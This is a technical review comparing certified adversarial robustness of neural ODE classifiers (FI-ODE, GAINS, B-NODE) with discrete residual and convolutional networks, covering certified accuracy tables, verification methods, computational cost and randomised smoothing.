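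*Certified Robust Invariant Polytope Training in Neural Controlled ODEs* (Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2026) avoids the grid for neural network controllers. It bounds the flow over each face of a polytope and combines the results into a sign check at a single point of a larger system. This method scaled to more than 50 state variables. The correct region in FI-ODE is also a polytope, so a similar check might work there, though bounds over a whole face would probably be looser than bounds over small boxes. The paper's two examples are control problems, not image classifiers.

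### Certified accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10

The table shows Huang and colleagues' results for L2 perturbations. They compare FI-ODE with monotone equilibrium networks (monDEQs), which compute their output from a state that applying the layer again does not change. Restrictions on the weights ensure that exactly one such state exists. This state is also an equilibrium of a related differential equation, so monDEQs are closely related to neural ODEs.

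| Dataset and radius | Method | Clean (%) | Under attack (%) | Certified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | Lipschitz monDEQ | 95.60 | 94.42 | 83.09 |
| MNIST, 0.1 | Semialgebraic monDEQ, 100 images | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| MNIST, 0.1 | FI-ODE | 99.35 | 99.09 | 95.75 |
| MNIST, 0.2 | Lipschitz monDEQ | 95.60 | 93.09 | 50.56 |
| MNIST, 0.2 | FI-ODE | 99.35 | 98.83 | 81.65 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.141 | Lipschitz monDEQ | 66.66 | 50.51 | below 7.37 |
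| CIFAR-10, 0.141 | FI-ODE | 78.34 | 67.45 | 42.27 |

The Lipschitz monDEQ, from Pabbaraju, Winston and Kolter, bounds how much the final output can change with the image. FI-ODE certifies far more images than the monDEQ at every radius. The monDEQ's 7.37% on CIFAR-10 is an upper limit because, according to an earlier version of the FI-ODE paper, Huang and colleagues took it from a result at the much smaller radius of 0.01. They suggest that limiting the whole network's Lipschitz constant restricts the network more than a condition on the flow at individual states does. The one-evaluation argument above weakens this explanation, since FI-ODE also limits the Lipschitz constant of g, and the value of g at the start already determines the class of every certified image.

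The semialgebraic method, from Tong Chen and colleagues, uses polynomial optimisation and gets tighter bounds, but takes 1,350 seconds per MNIST image. It certified 99 of 100 images, but with so small a sample the true share could be as low as 94%, so we can't tell from these data which of the two methods certifies more. The columns for accuracy under attack are not fully comparable either, because the monDEQs were tested with PGD and FI-ODE with the stronger AutoAttack.

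On CIFAR-10, a quarter of the images survive AutoAttack but have no certificate. Part of this gap must come from the verification method, since replacing the Lipschitz bounds with CROWN raised the share of certified images from 33.46% to 42.27% for the same network.

These radii are small. An L2 radius of 0.2 on MNIST allows a change of about 0.007 to every pixel, just under two grey levels. The L-infinity region of radius 0.1 contains the whole L2 region of radius 0.1, so the GAINS classifier with 89.0% certified accuracy at that L-infinity radius has at least 89.0% at the same L2 radius. FI-ODE certifies more images at this L2 radius, but the GAINS certificates also cover much larger changes. On CIFAR-10, FI-ODE certifies the larger region, which contains all changes within the GAINS L-infinity radius of 0.001 because their L2 length is at most 0.055. FI-ODE certifies 42.27% of images in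 its region, while GAINS certifies 57.1% in its smaller one. Clean accuracy is 78.34% for FI-ODE and 60.8% for GAINS.

### Which component carries the certificate

Huang and colleagues also trained versions of the CIFAR-10 classifier without some of its components and certified them all in the same way.

| Training | Orthogonal layers | Clean (%) | Under attack (%) | Certified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
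| Standard training | yes | 69.05 | 56.94 | 16.81 |
| LyaNet | yes | 73.15 | 64.87 | 41.43 |
| LyaNet with adaptive sampling | no | 82.83 | 74.81 | 0 |
| Full FI-ODE | yes | 78.34 | 67.45 | 42.27 |

Certification requires the orthogonal layers. Without them, the computed Lipschitz bound of g is around 10⁸, and the required rate at a radius of 0.141 would be about −20 million. The projection does not let V fall faster than about 2, so certification is impossible whatever the network has learned. The unrestricted network's 0% certified accuracy therefore reflects the size of the bound, and its accuracy under attack is the highest of all four networks.

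With orthogonal layers already in use, most of the gain in certified accuracy comes from the Lyapunov loss, which raises it from 16.81% to 41.43%. Adaptive sampling adds only 0.84 points, or 84 of 10,000 images, and Huang and colleagues do not report how much results vary between training runs for these classifiers. Adaptive sampling more clearly improves clean accuracy, which rises by about five points.

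### Barrier functions and a guarantee for the average image

Yang, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Certifiably Robust Neural ODE With Learning-Based Barrier Function*, use a similar condition but attach a different kind of guarantee to it. In their classifier, called B-NODE, the image sets the starting state as usual, and the logits are Wz(T). Their barrier function h is the margin between the correct logit and the best other logit, so h is positive when the prediction is correct. They ask for

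dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. A positive margin may then shrink but cannot turn negative, and a negative margin has to grow.

B-NODE does not start every image on the decision boundary, so it has a timing problem that FI-ODE avoids. The theorem of Yang and colleagues guarantees a correct prediction only from some later time onwards, which may be after T. With α(h) = h, which they use in training, even this guarantee can fail, because a margin that starts at −1 may follow −e^(−t), which never reaches zero. Their training loss uses a slightly stronger condition, dh/dt ≥ −h + m with a small positive m, under which the margin does become positive. With m = 0.1, a margin that starts at −1 can still take 2.4 units of time to reach zero.

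The loss adds three penalties to the usual classification loss: one on small or negative margins, one on violations of the barrier condition, and one on margins that change quickly at time T. Yang and colleagues evaluate these penalties on the final states of perturbed images, which they generate at random or with an attack. They do not bound the set of all states that allowed perturbations can produce, so training does not prove robustness for any image.

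Instead, they estimate how often the conditions hold for new images, using a technique called scenario optimisation. Suppose n training images come at random from some distribution, and let R̂ be the share that satisfies the sampled conditions after training. Let R be the probability that a new image from the same distribution satisfies the true conditions, for all allowed perturbations. With probability at least 1 − β over the choice of training images,

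R ≥ R̂ − κ(r), where κ(r) = 1 − (β / (n·C(n, r)))^(1/(n − r)).

This κ is not the rate in the Lyapunov loss. C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r images from n, and r is the size of a subset of the training images that would have produced the same network on its own. Because r is known only after training, the technique is called "wait and judge". For example, let n = 2,000 and β = 0.01, and suppose 200 images violate the conditions and would have produced the same network on their own. Then R̂ is 90%, κ is about 0.31, and the guarantee is that at least 59% of new images satisfy the conditions.

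Using 2,000 MNIST training images, Yang and colleagues obtained scenario bounds, which are lower bounds on the share of robust images in a population. At 99% confidence, the bound fell from 60.70% at a PGD radius of 0.01 to 53.44% at 0.05. These percentages differ in meaning from certified accuracies, because a certificate from GAINS or FI-ODE is a proof for one particular image. The scenario bound does not show whether the prediction for a given image is safe, and it no longer applies if new images come from a different distribution.

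It also depends on two strong assumptions. One is that if a training image satisfies the conditions for the sampled perturbations, it satisfies them for all perturbations. A verifier has to prove exactly this, and past attacks on neural ODEs give little reason to assume it. Yang and colleagues argue that large enough margins in the loss ensure it when the dynamics are bounded, but they give no way to check it for a trained network.

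The other assumption is that removing the images that satisfy the conditions would not change the trained network. This holds for support vector machines, where only the points on or inside the margin determine the result. In B-NODE, every image contributes to the classification loss, so removing any of them would normally change the weights. The bound remains valid without this assumption if r is the size of a training subset that reproduces the network. But that subset may have to include nearly all the images, in which case the bound guarantees almost nothing.

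## Certified accuracy and cost against discrete residual networks

Nobody appears to have trained a neural ODE and a residual network of the same size for certification and compared the results. Zeqiri and colleagues trained no discrete network, and Huang and colleagues compared FI-ODE only with other models based on differential equations or equilibria.

Existing direct comparisons measure accuracy under attack. *Towards Natural Robustness Against Adversarial Examples*, for instance, found neural ODEs more robust than a ResNet and attributed the ResNet's weakness to its step size of 1. But a residual block has no unique step size, because z + f(z) is both an Euler step of size 1 for dz/dt = f(z) and a step of size 0.1 for dz/dt = 10f(z). How much a perturbation grows depends on how strongly f varies with z, which depends on the weights.

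### A residual network of the same size

A fair discrete baseline for the GAINS classifier would keep its first two convolutions and its output layer and replace only the ODE block. The classifier has 45,866 parameters, of which 19,072 are in g, the ODE block's network. A residual block with the same two convolutions as g has the same number of parameters, so a residual network of equal size has exactly one block.

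Two Euler steps of size 1/2 use that block twice:

z₁ = z₀ + g(z₀, 0)/2 and z₂ = z₁ + g(z₁, 1/2)/2.

This is a residual network whose two blocks share weights. The time t enters as a constant extra channel, so away from the edges of the feature map it only shifts the biases. Two blocks with separate weights would bring the total to 64,938 parameters.

Zeqiri and colleagues already train this two-block network during their Euler warm-up, but they then switch to the controlled adaptive solver and never certify the discrete version. Keeping the Euler solver for the remaining 100 epochs, with the same loss and radii, would provide the missing comparison.

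### Certified accuracy for L-infinity perturbations

Until someone runs that experiment, the best available comparison is with larger convolutional networks. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) retrained the leading certified training methods in one code base with carefully tuned settings. Most of their results come from CNN7, a network of seven convolutional and linear layers without skip connections. It has over 10 million parameters, more than 200 times as many as the GAINS classifier.

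The table includes three of their training methods. IBP trains on interval bounds over the whole perturbation region, as GAINS does. TAPS uses interval bounds for the first part of the network and a PGD attack for the rest. MTL-IBP combines an adversarial loss and an interval loss in fixed proportions.

| Dataset | Radius | Classifier | Parameters | Clean (%) | Certified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
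| MNIST | 0.1 | GAINS, trained at 0.11 | 45,866 | 95.5 | 89.0 |
| MNIST | 0.1 | CNN7, IBP | over 10 million | 98.87 | 98.26 |
| MNIST | 0.1 | CNN7, TAPS | over 10 million | 99.16 | 98.52 |
| MNIST | 0.2 | GAINS, trained at 0.22 | 45,866 | 91.8 | 79.7 |
| MNIST | 0.3 | CNN7, IBP | over 10 million | 98.54 | 93.80 |
| MNIST | 0.3 | CNN7, TAPS | over 10 million | 98.56 | 93.95 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.001 | GAINS, trained at 0.001 | about 47,000 | 60.8 | 57.1 |
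| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | CNN7, IBP | over 10 million | 67.49 | 55.99 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | CNN7, MTL-IBP | over 10 million | 78.82 | 64.41 |

The figure of 47,000 is based on the assumption that the CIFAR-10 version of the GAINS classifier differs only in having three input channels. CTBENCH has no MNIST results at radius 0.2, but a proof for radius 0.3 also covers every smaller radius. CNN7's certified accuracy at 0.2 is therefore at least 93.95%, its result at 0.3, compared with 79.7% for GAINS at 0.2.

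A better verifier could not close this gap. PGD attacks on the GAINS classifiers succeed often enough that their true robust accuracy is at most 91.5% at a radius of 0.1 and 84.5% at 0.2. Both figures are below CNN7's certified accuracy, so the GAINS classifiers themselves must be less robust.

The difference may come from the GAINS classifier's smaller size rather than its ODE block. CNN7 trained at a radius of 0.2 keeps 98.87% clean accuracy, while the GAINS classifier trained at 0.22 keeps 91.8%, as one would expect if the smaller network lacked capacity. Mao and colleagues also trained a smaller five-layer network, CNN5, which reached 92.3% certified accuracy at radius 0.3 with IBP, only 1.5 points less than CNN7. But they don't give its parameter count, so this result doesn't show how well a discrete network as small as the GAINS classifier would do.

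The other possible explanation is the training recipe. Mao and colleagues trained CNN5 with IBP in their own code and in an earlier code base, using the same hyperparameters. Certified accuracy was 92.9% with their code and 81.8% with the earlier code. This 11-point difference is larger than the gap between GAINS and CNN7 with IBP at a radius of 0.1. They had found errors in how earlier programs handled batch normalisation, which the GAINS classifier does not use. Because such details can change certified accuracy this much, the published figures can't isolate the effect of continuous depth. On those figures, though, someone who needs a certified digit classifier today would do much better with a discrete network.

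On CIFAR-10, the GAINS radius of 0.001 is about one eighth of the 2/255 used for CNN7. Even at the larger radius, CNN7 with IBP certifies nearly the same share of images as GAINS, and MTL-IBP certifies 7 points more. Network size alone is unlikely to explain this, since the small convolutional network trained with SABR certified 57.7% at 2/255. CTBENCH does not include Fashion-MNIST, so it has no results to compare with those of GAINS on that dataset.

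GAINS certifies 0.0% accuracy for adversarially trained neural ODEs, and discrete networks can have the same problem. CNN7 trained against PGD kept 98.97% accuracy under attack on MNIST at a radius of 0.1, but the verifier certified none of the first ten images, with up to 1,000 seconds for each.

Papers from 2026 still use networks of this size. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) uses CNN7 for both the certified network and the teacher whose outputs guide its training. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) also trains with a teacher, and reports improvements in line with the best recent methods on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. It omits CIFAR-10 at 8/255 from that comparison because networks with limited Lipschitz constants perform best at that radius. Training on bounds has improved slowly at 8/255, from 32.0% of images certified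 by the interval-trained network of Gowal and colleagues in 2018 to 35.4% by the best CNN7 in CTBENCH.

Certified training also works for standard residual networks. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) trained a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with CROWN-IBP, which uses intervals for the hidden layers and linear bounds for the output. This network has eight residual blocks and about 11 million parameters, so it is no closer in size to the GAINS classifier than CNN7 is.

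### What fixed steps gain and give up

Verifiers for residual networks can process a neural ODE with fixed solver steps once it is unrolled. The main benefit is access to branch and bound, which no published verifier offers for adaptive solvers.

The two-input network from the beginning shows how it works. Linear bounds gave a smallest margin of 0.5, although the true value is 1.5, because the ReLU in y₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) was unstable. Branch and bound treats its two states separately:

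- If the ReLU is on, y₂ = x₁ + x₂ and the margin is 3.5 − 2x₂, which is at least 1.5.
- If it is off, y₂ = 0 and the margin is x₁ − x₂ + 3.5, which is also at least 1.5.

Together, the two cases give the exact answer. Large networks have too many unstable ReLUs to split them all, so the program splits the most influential ones first and stops when it finds a proof or runs out of time.

Mao and colleagues measured how much this adds for CNN7 on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. The table gives the percentage of images each verifier certified.

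| Training | Intervals | CROWN-IBP | Branch and bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 54.22 | 54.57 | 55.99 |
| SABR | 12.12 | 44.79 | 63.61 |
| MTL-IBP | 0.62 | 23.31 | 64.41 |

For the network trained with IBP, branch and bound adds less than two points of certified accuracy. GAINS trains similarly, so branch and bound would probably add little to its current networks. But the best method on CIFAR-10 gives the interval loss a weight of only 1% at this radius, and intervals can certify almost none of the resulting network's robustness. If a neural ODE were trained this way, a verifier without branch and bound could certify very little. The adaptive solver therefore also rules out the training methods that currently do best at small radii.

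Unrolled networks can also use other improvements. *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (Maleki, Sadig and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure called CORE, which tries a fast verifier on each wrong class first and uses slower, more precise ones only for the classes that remain. On a fully connected MNIST network, CORE cut the average verification time by up to 86.3% without losing any certificates.

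Fixed-step solvers lack the error control of adaptive solvers. For example, the equation dz/dt = −5z shrinks z to 0.7% of its starting value by time 1. An Euler step of size 1/2 multiplies z by −1.5, so two steps give 2.25 times the starting value. An adaptive solver with a reasonable tolerance would reject these steps, but a fixed-step solver continues without warning.

Solver error matters less in a classifier than in a physical simulation, because the certificate covers the computation that runs, and training adjusts the weights to that computation even if it follows the flow poorly. The drawback is that the weights are then tied to one solver, as *ResNet After All* found. Every image also receives the same amount of computation, which is more than easy images need but blocks attacks like AntiNODE that try to slow the solver down.

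Smaller fixed steps approximate the ODE's solution more closely but make verification harder. With fifty Euler steps of 0.02, the ODE block in the MNIST classifier would contain 100 ReLU layers. At that depth, interval bounds would probably be too loose to be useful unless the network had been trained with them.

### Counting the cost

The number of multiplications for each version of the small MNIST classifier can be calculated from the sizes of the encoder and g. The two convolutions before the ODE block need about 0.52 million multiplications per image, and each evaluation of g needs 0.30 million. An ordinary dopri5 run evaluates g six times per step, and the table uses an illustrative four steps. The table's last row gives the upper limit for GAINS, a trajectory graph with 282 vertices and one abstract step at each.

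| Computation | Evaluations of g | Multiplications (millions) | ReLU layers | Layer visits for linear bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One residual block | 1 | 0.83 | 4 | 10 |
| Two Euler steps | 2 | 1.13 | 6 | 21 |
| Four dopri5 steps, one trajectory | 24 | 7.8 | 50 | 1,275 |
| Largest trajectory graph | 1,692 | 515 | 3,386 | 5.7 million |

The last column counts how often a backward pass crosses a ReLU layer if the verifier computes linear bounds for every layer. The first layer needs no crossing, the second needs one, and so on, for a total of n(n + 1)/2 crossings for n layers and the output. If the verifier uses only intervals, the work is about twice the number of multiplications in the table.

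Four dopri5 steps therefore take about 9 times as much computation as one residual block in ordinary use, and over 100 times as much in a linear verifier. The trajectory graph may add much more, although graphs for well-trained networks are probably far smaller than the limit. Zeqiri and colleagues do not report typical sizes.

Training also requires more computation. According to Mao and colleagues, interval training takes twice as long per batch as ordinary training, and CROWN-IBP takes four times as long. SABR and MTL-IBP take M + 2 times as long, where M is the number of attack steps. In GAINS training, four trajectories of four steps each require up to 96 interval evaluations of g per image, compared with one for a residual network with a single block. Training on the nominal trajectory alone, which did almost as well in the earlier ablation, would cut the 96 evaluations to 24.

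CTBENCH and GAINS both used an RTX 2080 Ti graphics card for MNIST, but Zeqiri and colleagues give no training or certification times for GAINS. In CTBENCH, training CNN7 with IBP on MNIST at a radius of 0.1 took 35 minutes, and processing 10,000 test images took 42 minutes, or 0.25 seconds per image. At a radius of 0.3, verification took 3.2 seconds per image. The CTBENCH runs for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 used a newer card, an NVIDIA L4. Training with MTL-IBP took 10 hours and verification took 75 hours, or 27 seconds per image.

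The other methods for neural ODEs are slower, even though their networks are mostly smaller. FI-ODE takes 240 seconds to verify a CIFAR-10 image with CROWN, and the star-set method took 29 minutes for a digit on its largest model. Verifying discrete networks with branch and bound also takes substantial compute. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) ran it on a cluster with four H100 processors per node.

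### Residual networks that cannot amplify a perturbation

FI-ODE certifies L2 perturbations, and its CIFAR-10 radius of 0.141 equals 36/255, a common test radius for discrete networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1. Such a network never increases the distance between two inputs. With the same factor √2 as in the FI-ODE condition, an image is certified if

f(x)ₜ − f(x)ⱼ > √2·ε for every wrong class j.

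At ε = 0.141 this requires a logit gap of 0.2. The verifier needs one ordinary pass through the network and a subtraction.

An ordinary residual block does not have this property. If f has a Lipschitz constant of 1, then z + f(z) can double a distance, and ten such blocks can multiply it by 1,024. Convex potential layers avoid this by imitating a flow that never pushes states apart,

dz/dt = −Wᵀ·ReLU(Wz + b).

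The right-hand side is the negative gradient of a convex function, so the state always moves downhill on a bowl-shaped surface. A single Euler step of size 2/‖W‖², where ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector, gives the layer

z − (2/‖W‖²)·Wᵀ·ReLU(Wz + b).

To see why this layer cannot increase distances, take two inputs that differ by d. The outputs of the ReLU then differ by DWd, where D is a diagonal matrix with entries between 0 and 1. The outputs of the layer differ by

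(I − (2/‖W‖²)·WᵀDW)·d.

The matrix WᵀDW is symmetric, with eigenvalues between 0 and ‖W‖². The matrix in brackets therefore has eigenvalues between −1 and 1 and cannot lengthen d. The proof fails with a larger step. For example, with W = 1, b = 0 and a step of 3, the layer maps positive z to −2z, which doubles distances.

These layers exactly preserve a stability property of a continuous flow in a discrete network. SODEF and similar defences tried to achieve stability by training, whereas these layers guarantee it for all weights and inputs, with no solver error to bound.

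A second approach uses orthogonal layers, as FI-ODE does. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, build them from reflections. For a matrix V with linearly independent columns, the layer

z − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀz

reverses the part of z that lies in the space spanned by the columns of V and leaves the rest unchanged. It even has the form of a residual block, with a linear f. Their loss function enlarges the logit gap for most training images instead of concentrating on a few. They report better certified robustness than existing methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet and ImageNet.

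The last three of these datasets have 100, 200 and 1,000 classes. FI-ODE cannot scale to them because its grid would need too many points. On CIFAR-10, a discrete network can certify at least as many images as FI-ODE (42.27%), since the single-evaluation classifier described earlier does so without an ODE.

On MNIST, the L-infinity results can be compared directly with FI-ODE because the certificates at 0.3 also cover every change with an L2 length of at most 0.2. At that L2 radius, CNN7 with TAPS certifies at least 93.95% of digits and FI-ODE certifies 81.65%. At 0.1, CNN7 certifies at least 98.52% and FI-ODE 95.75%. FI-ODE has slightly higher clean accuracy, at 99.35% compared with 98.56% and 99.16% for the two CNN7 networks. The same conversion does not help on CIFAR-10, because a certificate at an L-infinity radius of 8/255 covers all L2 changes of length up to 8/255, but not all those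 of length up to 36/255.

### A statistical certificate for either model

Randomised smoothing avoids the question of what happens inside the network. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the image, classifies each copy and outputs the most frequent class. If that class has a probability of at least p under the noise, the prediction of this smoothed classifier cannot change within an L2 radius of

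R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The probability itself is unknown, so the method uses a lower confidence limit for p that it estimates from samples.

*Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* gives typical settings for CIFAR-10. With σ = 0.25, the program uses 100 noisy copies to choose the class and another 10,000 to estimate a lower limit for p, with a 0.1% risk of error per image. It abstains if the lower limit is below one half. Certifying the FI-ODE radius of 0.141 with this noise requires a lower limit of about 0.71. The largest radius these settings can certify is 0.80, which requires all 10,000 copies to agree and corresponds to a lower limit of 0.9993.

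The method needs only the network's predictions, so it applies to a neural ODE with an ordinary adaptive solver as well as to a residual network. It doesn't require controlled step sizes, a trajectory graph or certified training. The noisy copies must be classified independently, however. Software that chooses common step sizes for a whole batch violates this condition, because each prediction can then depend on the other copies in the batch.

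However, the certificate applies to the smoothed classifier and holds only with high probability. Certifying each image also takes about 10,000 runs, and by the count above, each run of the four-step dopri5 classifier takes 9 times as much computation as a run of the network with one residual block. Faster variants exist, and *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) tests one on a Raspberry Pi 4 with up to 10,000 samples.

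Smoothing is much weaker for L-infinity perturbations. An L-infinity radius of 0.1 on MNIST corresponds to an L2 radius of 2.8. Certifying that radius with 10,000 noisy copies would require σ of about 0.875, almost the full range from black to white, even if the network gave every copy the same class. On CIFAR-10, Mao and colleagues quote 52.0% certified accuracy at 2/255 for the best smoothing method they found, compared with 64.4% for their own best network. At 8/255 the figures are 14.6% and 35.4%.

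### The case for continuous depth

Neural ODEs share weights across depth and so need fewer parameters, which is one argument for using them. Sharing weights saves memory but not verification time, because a verifier has to bound each use of the weights separately. A residual network can also share its weights, as the two Euler steps do, so the memory saving does not depend on an adaptive solver.

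The case for neural ODEs is stronger with irregularly sampled time series than with images, which have no time axis. The hospital records that Zeqiri and colleagues used contain 35 kinds of measurement, taken at uneven intervals over up to 48 hours. A neural ODE can evolve its hidden state for exactly the time between two measurements, while a residual network with a fixed number of identical steps has no natural way to use that information.

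For forecasts at least 24 hours ahead on these data, training with GAINS at a radius of 0.2 made 89.4% of forecasts certifiable at a radius of 0.1 and raised the average error from 0.512 to 0.537. The comparison is again incomplete, because Zeqiri and colleagues did not test a discrete recurrent network that receives the time gaps as an extra input.

Their forecasting model needs the controlled adaptive solver and its graph only in the decoder, which produces the forecast. The encoder, which reads the measurements, takes a single Euler step across each gap between them, with the length of the gap as the step size, so it has only one possible trajectory.
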